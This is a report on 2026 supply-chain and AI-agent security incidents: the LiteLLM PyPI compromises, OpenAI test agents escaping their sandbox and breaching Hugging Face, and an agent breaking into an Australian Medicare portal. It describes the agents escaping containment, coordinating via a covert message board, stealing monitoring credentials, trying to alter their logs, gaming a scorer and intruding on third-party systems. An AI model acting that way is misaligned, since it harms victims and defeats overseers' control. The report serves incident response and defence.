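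Pinning means naming the exact release that a program should install. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or 102,000 an hour, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of them were unpinned. If 46% were, the formula gives 102,000 × 2.53 × 0.46, or about 119,000. PyPI derived its estimate from the download count, so the match is not an independent check. The formula is still useful for working out what could have reduced the damage:

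| Scenario | Hours online | Share pinned | Malicious installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 2.53 | 54% | 119,000 |
| PyPI acts on the first report at once | 1.32 | 54% | 62,000 |
| More users pin versions | 2.53 | 90% | 26,000 |
| Both | 1.32 | 90% | 13,000 |

Withdrawing the package does not remove it from machines that already have it. Suppose one in ten of the 119,000 downloads went to a machine that stays in use, and owners take an average of five days after the withdrawal to remove the package. Those 11,900 machines would have run it for an average of about 1.3 hours each while it was online, or about 15,000 machine-hours in total, and would run it for another 1.4 million machine-hours after the withdrawal.

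The second dwell time matters most for a backdoor that keeps receiving new commands. Malware that steals keys may finish in minutes, but its victims remain exposed until they replace the keys, which can be long after a temporary build server has been deleted.

### The second compromise, in October

In October, attackers published malware through LiteLLM's own release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. LiteLLM quickly noticed, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

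On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform's agents needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave full control over every repository and bypassed the extra identity checks that GitHub requires for sensitive actions.

Over the next 11 days, the attacker stole more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM restricted who could approve changes to its release process. When the attacker failed to get a malicious change approved, they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction. Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.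 Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

The release process built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. The PyPI release was frozen by 13:23, but the Docker images stayed online until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people with access to that registry. Containment therefore took about 25 minutes on PyPI and 80 minutes for the images, and much of the difference arose because too few people had been given the access needed to act.

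Singh (2026) analysed the malware in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. It stole the same kinds of credentials as in March, as well as browser passwords, tokens for AI tools, and the model providers' keys from the proxy's database. It also installed a backdoor that ran the stealer again every hour and downloaded new code from the attacker. This made the dwell time in the second compromise more dangerous than in March.

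The affected users were different too. KIberblick reports that the official Docker image was safe in March, but that in October general tags such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were not affected.

Affected users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling version 1.106.2, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). The usual installer, pip, is a Python program, so running it first would have started the malware again. As in March, users also had to replace every secret the machine could reach.

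LiteLLM responded as if all its credentials had been stolen. It removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers.

### What each safeguard does

Some safeguards keep a malicious component out, while others shorten the response after it gets in:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it speeds up afterwards |
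|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | Nothing by itself | Finding the systems that contain a malicious version |
| Pinned versions | Automatic installation of a new malicious release | Ruling out systems that could not have installed it |
| Signed provenance | Use of releases from outside the official process, if users check | Tracing a release to the code and build process behind it |
| Scanning model files | Loading files with recognisable malicious code | Searching stored models after researchers describe a new attack |
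| Revocation | New downloads, and further use of stolen keys | Limiting the damage once somebody has detected the attack |

A software bill of materials lists every package in a program and its version. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and their origins, so if a base model turns out to be corrupt, its users can find the models fine-tuned from it. A company with 300 services might search these lists for LiteLLM 1.82.8 in minutes, while staff who spent half an hour inspecting each service would need 150 hours.

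The inventory has to cover what actually runs, including on developers' machines and in the tools their AI agents start. McMahon's project used a safe, older version of LiteLLM, but the malware arrived through a local tool server that the code editor started automatically. FutureSearch explains that the software launching this server downloaded the latest LiteLLM because nobody had pinned the version. An inventory of the project's code would have shown only the safe version.

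In March, version pins protected roughly half of LiteLLM's installs. A pin that includes the file's hash also rejects a file that an attacker has swapped under an old version number. FutureSearch warns that a developer's pins protect only that developer's builds. People who install the developer's own package can still get any LiteLLM version that its published requirements allow. Pins also keep old flaws in place until somebody updates the pinned versions.

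PyPI also recommends refusing releases less than three days old, which would have excluded all three malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises users to scan for vulnerabilities and let urgent fixes through. If everybody waits, fewer people may notice an attack. McMahon discovered the March malware only because the editor installed it almost at once. But researchers can examine a package without running it, and several groups scan PyPI regularly, so a waiting period is probably still worthwhile.

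**Signed provenance.** A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. Neither of the malicious March releases had a matching release on GitHub, so users who checked would have had reason to reject both. PyPI also offers Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived upload keys with short-lived ones tied to a particular build process. FutureSearch wrote that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the March attack, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* claims it removes the attack route entirely.

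The October attack shows the limit of that claim. LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishers after March, but an attacker who controls the official build process can produce malware with genuine signatures. Singh exposed the tampering by comparing the published source files with LiteLLM's public code. One added line in a settings file made the build software include a folder called "cook", and no public commit contained it. Comparing each release with its source takes more work than checking a signature, but it can catch this kind of attack.

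**Scanning model files.** Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when somebody loads the file. Scanners search these files for calls to dangerous functions. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the format. The scanners in its tests missed some known malicious models.

Scanners do much worse against attackers who try to evade them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which common AI frameworks load pickle files, and existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them. It also found 133 pieces of ordinary library code that an attacker could use to run commands, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these.

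*PickleBall* instead identifies the functions a genuine model needs and blocks all others. This rejected every malicious model in the test but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. A company that tried to load 1,000 similar harmless models would have about 200 refused. It could instead require a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and no executable code. Neither approach can detect a backdoor in the weights.

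**Revocation.** After a registry withdraws a release, copies can remain in users' download caches and in images they have already built. LiteLLM's failure to revoke the key from May shows why a team should test that the old key no longer works before closing the case.

### A few registries and many unknown users

Much of the AI supply chain passes through a few services, including PyPI for packages, GitHub for source code and Hugging Face for models. This concentration can make a response easier. For example, PyPI stopped new installs of the March malware from its registry with a single decision. But concentration also lets attackers reach many users through a few services, and registries are targets themselves, as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows.

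Attackers can use keys stolen from one project to compromise the next. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the March campaign from Trivy to packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, then to tools from the security company Checkmarx, to LiteLLM, and on 27 March to Telnyx, another Python package. A victim that is slow to replace its keys may therefore give attackers a way into another project.

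PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies partly on outside researchers to find malware. For Telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM. The Telnyx quarantine may have been slower because the system required several reports before acting. The Telnyx malware was online for 3 hours 42 minutes. Automation can shorten the time between a report and quarantine, but someone has to notice the malware first.

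After a package is withdrawn, someone has to tell its users, but nobody has a list of them. PyPI lets people download packages without an account, so it can count downloads but can't email users. LiteLLM knows its paying customers, but some victims may never have heard of the package because another program installed it. FutureSearch's count of 2,337 dependent packages understates the problem because it includes only direct dependencies.

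In March, news of the attack on LiteLLM spread through blog posts, Reddit and mailing lists. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, sent one security list the official advisory almost 28 hours after the first malicious upload. Companies can match the advisory's identifier, PYSEC-2026-2, against their inventories. On LiteLLM's GitHub page, bots flooded the discussion of the attack. FutureSearch cites an analysis by the researcher Rami McCarthy, who found a 76% overlap between these accounts and those that had suppressed earlier warnings about Trivy.

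Errors in a warning can also leave victims uninformed. LiteLLM shared scripts that search a company's build records for the malicious versions, but by default they cover only jobs that started by 12:44 UTC. According to PyPI's times, the malware was available for another 27 minutes. At the average rate, people would have downloaded it about 21,000 times in that period. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check. But a user who installed it at 12:30 would have felt safe if they had read only that it was online for about 40 minutes from 10:39.

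Some warnings now go to selected users first. LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry for fixes to its most severe flaws, because attackers with AI agents can use a public fix as a guide to exploiting the flaw. Organisations with access can update before the fix is published, but until then everyone else runs vulnerable software without knowing it. This trade-off may be reasonable for a flaw that attackers haven't found, but holding back a warning about malware that people have already installed would only lengthen the second dwell time.

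The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted listed incident sharing among both the most important projects and the most cost-effective ones. The project would build trusted channels between AI laboratories, the rest of industry and government. A small retailer may not belong to any such channel, but it can automatically check its software inventory against public advisories every hour. It would then learn of a malicious package soon after an advisory appeared, even if the package's maintainers didn't know the retailer used it.

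## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the model registry Hugging Face without being told to. The event was therefore a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. Monitoring software at both companies detected signs of trouble. But Hugging Face's system didn't page the on-call team when it should have, and OpenAI's staff investigated an early warning, understood much of it and let the test continue.

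### The test and the message board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program. OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, took part in the break-in. The research model, which was trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage.

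The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. They found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They also used it as an improvised message board to leave notes for one another. The tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

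Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

Accounts of the motive differ. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agent was trying to steal the test solutions. METR and Redwood, who could also read the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly, and that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Hugging Face had thousands of the agents' commands, but it was hard to infer the agents' purpose from the commands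 alone.

### The dates at each company

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. OpenAI had two episodes, separated by a clean-up on 5 and 6 July. All times are in UTC.

| Event | OpenAI, first episode | OpenAI, second episode | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised action | 26 May, 18:24: agents reach the internet indirectly | 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the internet again | 11 July, 04:38: agents extract secrets from a production server |
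| First warning sign | Late May: a team sees forbidden internet access | 19 July, 12:03: alert about unusual account activity | During the attack: several monitoring tools produce signals |
| Detection | 5 July: staff open a security incident after an outage late on 4 July | 19 July: staff investigate the alert | Probably 13 July |
| Containment | 5 July: staff take Artifactory offline | From 19 July, 17:37: staff stop the test runs | 13 July, by 14:14: staff cut off access |
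| Attribution | 27 June: staff trace the activity to ExploitGym | 20 July: staff link it to Hugging Face's breach | 20 July: OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| Public disclosure | 5 August, in a conference talk | 21 July | 16 July |

The table's starting dates are partly a matter of choice. OpenAI's timeline records an agent writing a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet. On 26 May, agents used Hugging Face accounts whose access tokens were exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, so the table starts Hugging Face's column on 11 July.

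| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First indirect internet access (26 May) to the outage (4 July) | 39 days |
| Renewed internet access (8 July) to the alert (19 July) | 11.5 days |
| OpenAI's alert to the first action to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First theft of secrets from Hugging Face to the end of access | 57 hours 36 minutes |
| First foothold to control of several Hugging Face clusters | Under 13 hours |
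| End of access at Hugging Face to OpenAI's discovery of the link | 7 days |

OpenAI's first dwell time ranges from almost nothing to 40 days, depending on which event counts as detection. A team saw the forbidden internet access around the day it began, a monitoring tool raised an alert after 32 days, and staff opened a security incident after 40. The 40-day figure is the most useful because neither earlier detection led to an effective response.

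Accounts of the 13 hours also differ on timing. OpenAI says the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, then gained administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of servers managed together) around midnight and to others early the next day. According to *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline by the security company Intelliway, the agent was exploring the cluster by 10:10 and obtained a credential with administrator rights across the environment at 22:43, about 12.5 hours later. The starting points are six hours apart, but both versions fit the figure of under 13 hours.

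### Who noticed first

When OpenAI (2026) first took responsibility on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's systems. The August report gives a clearer timeline, in which Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

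OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned an attack on its own servers, and nobody there connected it with Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to describe how the company discovered the connection. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an intruder had used them. Hugging Face also said it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

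Hugging Face noticed the break-in six days before OpenAI's alert. In late May, OpenAI's staff had already seen the behaviour that led to it. Each company had information that the other needed, but they didn't connect it until a week after the attack ended.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry. The company detected the attack from a combination of signals rather than any single one. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, says the detection happened "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The agents had first obtained secrets early on Saturday 11 July, so the dwell time was about two days. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days.

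Two days was still too long. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the software correctly combined the signals but didn't raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* instead concludes that the signals weren't correlated during the attack. Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's statement that correlation exposed the compromise. Both say the severity was too low, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

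The severity rating may have been low because each step looked minor. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each of the agents' early probes fell below the thresholds for escalation. The techniques were not new either. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, says its existing rules already watch for this kind of behaviour. Elastic has an interest in making that claim, but it is consistent with the signals that Hugging Face's own tools produced.

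An earlier page could have helped, because the attack was slow enough for people to interrupt. These are the actions that Hugging Face recovered for each day, as noze reports them:

| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

The total of about 17,600 actions overstates the activity inside Hugging Face. The first two days were mostly preparation on other companies' systems, so at most about 12,700 actions came after the break-in began. On Saturday the agents averaged just over five actions a minute, compared with 19 for the VAULT PANDA agent.

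If Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access at midnight on Saturday, it would have prevented only 29% of the recorded actions. It would still have prevented the theft of its private source code, which the agents copied early on Monday. But the agents had already obtained administrator access by midnight. To prevent that, a responder would have had to act on Saturday afternoon or evening.

Barriers inside the network limited the damage while nobody was responding. Intelliway reports that Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations against a credential store, and that an allow list kept the agents out of the company's managed databases. The agents tried to insert a malicious script into the company's software build process, but a policy blocked it. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. The agents succeeded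 where permissions were too broad. One stored secret held 136 production keys, and one shared credential gave administrator rights on several clusters.

### When safeguards block the defender

After the attack, Hugging Face had to work out what thousands of automated actions had done. Its staff used language-model agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days they would normally expect. The staff also had the unusual advantage of having some of the attacking agents' own logs, which they had retrieved while stopping the intrusion. These logs came from an outside machine that the attacking agents were using as a base.

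Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which noze names as Claude Opus and Fable. The work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own servers. Doing so also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

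The decoding that followed made a large difference to the clean-up because the agents had scrambled much of their data. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. A team relying on that search would have replaced those and left the rest in use.

EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) makes clear that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in the forensic review, after staff had contained the intrusion. Some news coverage gave the model too much credit. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) says that Hugging Face used it to "rein in" the agent, and describes fears that American safeguards could drive customers towards Chinese competitors. The safeguards delayed the investigation, but there is no evidence that they prolonged the break-in.

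The safeguards serve a purpose, because a provider that unlocked its models for anyone claiming to be a defender would also help attackers. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, told Claude that they worked for security firms. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A provider can vet defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. But approval doesn't guarantee that a model will answer a defender's requests during an incident, and SANS advises companies to have a tested fallback model as well.

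A fallback model can still misread the evidence. According to SANS, the log was full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software. A person or model investigating it could easily have reported damage that never happened.

### Cleaning up at Hugging Face

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised servers. It had to rebuild them because the agents had set up copies on eleven servers, and the copies restarted one another, so deleting them individually wouldn't have been enough.

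The company revoked the affected credentials, then began rotating secrets more widely as a precaution. That precaution was sensible because the agents had also stolen a key for signing access tokens. Anyone holding that key could create valid new tokens, even after the company had cancelled every token it knew about.

Hugging Face also compared its published software with known-good fingerprints and found no tampering. It advised users to replace their own access tokens, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. At that point it still didn't know which model had attacked it, but this didn't delay the containment or clean-up, because a stolen key has to be revoked no matter who stole it.

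### Three warnings at OpenAI

In its August report, OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. The report does not describe any follow-up action.

The second was an alert on Saturday 27 June about an agent scanning the network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and understood that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and two days later they were running their own programs on it.

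This is understandable because ExploitGym tests hacking, so some hacking is normal there and most alerts are probably harmless. But a pause would have cost little. Suppose that pausing the run for a weekend cost $50,000 and an escape would cost $5 million. The threshold formula for automatic stops then gives 50,000 ÷ 5,050,000, so a pause was worthwhile if the chance of an escape was above about 1%. The responders already knew that agents were moving through the network in a way nobody had intended.

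The third warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw. The leaders of the response didn't grasp how important the message board was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again by another route. On the same day they built a new message board.

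In its clean-up, OpenAI treated a control incident like an ordinary break-in. It fixed the service but then gave similar agents similar tasks, including some that may have been impossible.

A smaller clue came on 6 July, almost five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, when the rebuilt service refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. Ordinary package downloads don't need to make such requests. The report mentions no follow-up, though an alert on refused requests would have shown staff that agents were still looking for a way out.

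### The five hours after the alert

On Sunday 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Much of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in between:

| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal cloud credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
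| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the tasks they had been set |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the runs |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. The agents had already set off the alert by then, and OpenAI doesn't report that they used these credentials to interfere with the tool. But an attacker who wanted to stay hidden could have tried, which is a strong reason to keep a monitoring system's credentials away from the systems it monitors.

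Containment then took days. Early on 20 July, staff disabled 311 parts of Artifactory that agents were using to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They later removed Artifactory from that research environment. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. This response went further than the one on 5 July because it removed the agents' means of communication and stopped the models.

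### What OpenAI changed

During training and evaluations, OpenAI now uses software to read its frontier models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write down while working) and to check their actions for signs such as deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI claims that this system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

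That is plausible, since the agents reached the internet about three days before the breach. They were also very open in their reasoning, even about tricking the scorer. They tried to tamper with records of their own actions, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

Still, the claim is weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, so we would expect those searches to find it. The August report also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters especially in a test where hacking is normal. An outside test published in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

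An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, as the events of 27 June showed. OpenAI therefore aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the activity. Meeting these deadlines on 19 July would have stopped the runs by about 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that the deadlines apply to alerts from the older security tool as well as those based on the models' reasoning.

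The new rule requires a pause after a true alert, so it might also have changed the decision on 27 June, when the responders considered a true alert acceptable. But a team could still call an alert false by arguing that hacking is the purpose of the test. OpenAI is drawing up severity levels and deciding who has authority to stop an experiment, which should leave less room for that argument. It is also building tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, but until those work, meeting the 30-minute target depends on someone responding.

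OpenAI is making other changes that don't depend on detection. It has restricted internet access from its research systems and now requires high-risk agents to run inside isolated virtual machines, with a separate layer of network controls around them. It is also adding decoys to its monitoring.

### A security failure or an AI failure?

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI's report makes ordinary bad design sound like a remarkable feat by its models. OpenAI gave agents trained to find weaknesses write access to a shared service connected to the internet. Horatau mainly faults OpenAI for not assuming a breach. Builders of web browsers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually break out of a sandbox, and they plan for it.

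The facts largely support this. The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to start the message board, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential with write permission. OpenAI replies that its environment had several security measures and that the agents used previously unknown flaws to get past them. But the assumption of breach is meant to prepare defenders for such flaws.

One of Horatau's criticisms is less certain. On 19 July a different OpenAI model found material for forging administrator credentials that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used it to regain control. Horatau blames the clean-up after the first compromise for leaving it there. But according to OpenAI's list of events, the theft of a signing key happened on 13 July, a week after that clean-up, so the material was probably left by agents whose second takeover nobody had yet noticed. That would make this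 a failure of detection.

The title of Horatau's post also overstates the case. Standard security practice could have contained the agents, but it wouldn't have explained why they kept trying to get out. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the program and received credit for a correct answer. The people who train the model have to remove that cause, so they need to be part of the incident response.

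Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. One reader of his blog replied that intent would be hard to prove and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

Outside checks on OpenAI's account are limited. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The report is good evidence about what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it doesn't test OpenAI's account of how it responded on 19 July.

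### Intrusions found afterwards

OpenAI searched its records after the incident and found that agents in other evaluations had used a few more accounts on outside services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

The intrusion in Anthropic's case happened in January 2026 and became public more than five months later. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face ten days after it began. Hugging Face had noticed that attack and said so within days, but an intrusion that nobody notices can stay hidden until the developer looks for it, so the longer delay doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring was worse.

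Such a search depends on old records. If test logs were deleted after 90 days, January's would have been gone by the start of May. Test logs should be treated the same way as logs from a live service, since an agent under test may be running with fewer safeguards than any model a customer can use.

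## What do governments expect, and how soon must others be told?

In September 2026 the Australian government learned from an OpenAI email that one of the company's agents had broken into a government data portal in June. OpenAI had found the intrusion by searching old records of its agents' runs. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't close the way in or check what the intruder took, so telling the victim is part of the response. Governments have started to set expectations and deadlines for reporting incidents, but the deadlines run only from when somebody notices the incident, and the reports go to regulators.

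### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

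| Interval (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Length |
|---|---|
| Break-in (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email (10 September, 02:42) | At least 29 days |
| Email to the moment agency staff saw it (11 September, 14:12) | 35.5 hours |
| Staff seeing the email to their confirming the flaw (15 September) | 4 days |

The dwell time at Services Australia was therefore about 84 days, if it ended when staff saw the email. Mandiant's 2025 median for intrusions that an outsider reported was 25 days. When a victim notices nothing itself, its dwell time is a simple sum:

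victim's dwell time = developer's time to detect + developer's delay in telling + victim's delay in reading

A reporting deadline can shorten only the middle term. If OpenAI had sent its email within 72 hours of 12 August, the dwell time would have fallen from 84 days to about 58. Halving the time OpenAI took to detect the break-in would have cut the dwell time to about 57 days.

The agent was active in the portal for only part of those 84 days. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up lasting access. But the flaw let anyone run instructions on the server without an account or password. It stayed open while the agency was unaware of it, and someone malicious could have found it in that time.

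Evidence can also be lost during a delay. If the agency kept its logs for 90 days, as many organisations do, its record of the break-in would have been deleted on 17 September, six days after staff saw the email. It would then have had to rely solely on OpenAI's account of what the agent did. A SANS checklist drawn from the Hugging Face incident covers this problem. It includes the question of whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files or could only report finding no evidence of tampering.

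OpenAI's choice of address added another day and a half of delay. It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, although the agency has a security operations centre that works around the clock. Staff then treated the message as a report of a potential vulnerability and spent several days checking whether the flaw was real. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. A phone call telling the operations centre that OpenAI's agent had broken into the agency's server on 19 June would probably have moved the case faster.

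The government made the case public later that month. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports Albanese's criticism of OpenAI's response.

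### Ten voluntary practices

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA set out what they expect of developers when an agent causes a control incident. They arranged ten voluntary practices in five stages, the last of which is reporting. The cases from the summer of 2026 show what each practice is for:

| Stage | Practice | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | OpenAI's test agents could all write to one shared package service |
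| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | On 27 June, on-call staff understood an alert and let the test continue |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | OpenAI's report mentions no follow-up to three refused connections on 6 July |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Agents stole credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Hugging Face had to decode scrambled data to find most of the exposed secrets |
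| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first shutdown |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Services Australia waited at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the break-in |
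| Report | 9. Notify government | OpenAI's email took nine days to reach Australia's cyber coordinator |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face disclosed it |

Besides limiting an agent's access and network connections, developers should tell it clearly what its task covers and what it may not do. Clear instructions make a control incident easier to recognise, though they won't stop an agent that ignores them. If nobody has told a research agent that it may read only public data, its developer can dispute afterwards whether the agent broke a rule. The definition of a control incident limits that dispute by counting implicit policies as well as explicit ones.

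Developers also need a way to block or end an agent's activity quickly. The agencies say an AI system should test these controls only where any actions it takes outside its task couldn't harm critical systems.

To prepare staff, developers should first write down the signs of an incident or near-miss and a way to score its severity. They should then run drills that include recovery and reporting, and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect their findings sooner in July.

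Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want policies governing when a developer takes a model or a test offline. They want senior executives to hear the risks and then be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project.

The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors, but Johnson reports a dispute over who these should be. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for a case like Medicare, where the urgent work was to secure a server and notify its owner. It is less persuasive when investigators need to learn why an agent broke in, as METR and Redwood helped to do in the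 Hugging Face case.

### Whom the practices address

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. In its announcement, NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses SI to adopt them, especially those that defend national security systems or belong to the defence industry. For most of these organisations, only some of the measures are practical. For example, a retailer that rents a model can restrict its agent's network access, but it can't inspect the model's training runs.

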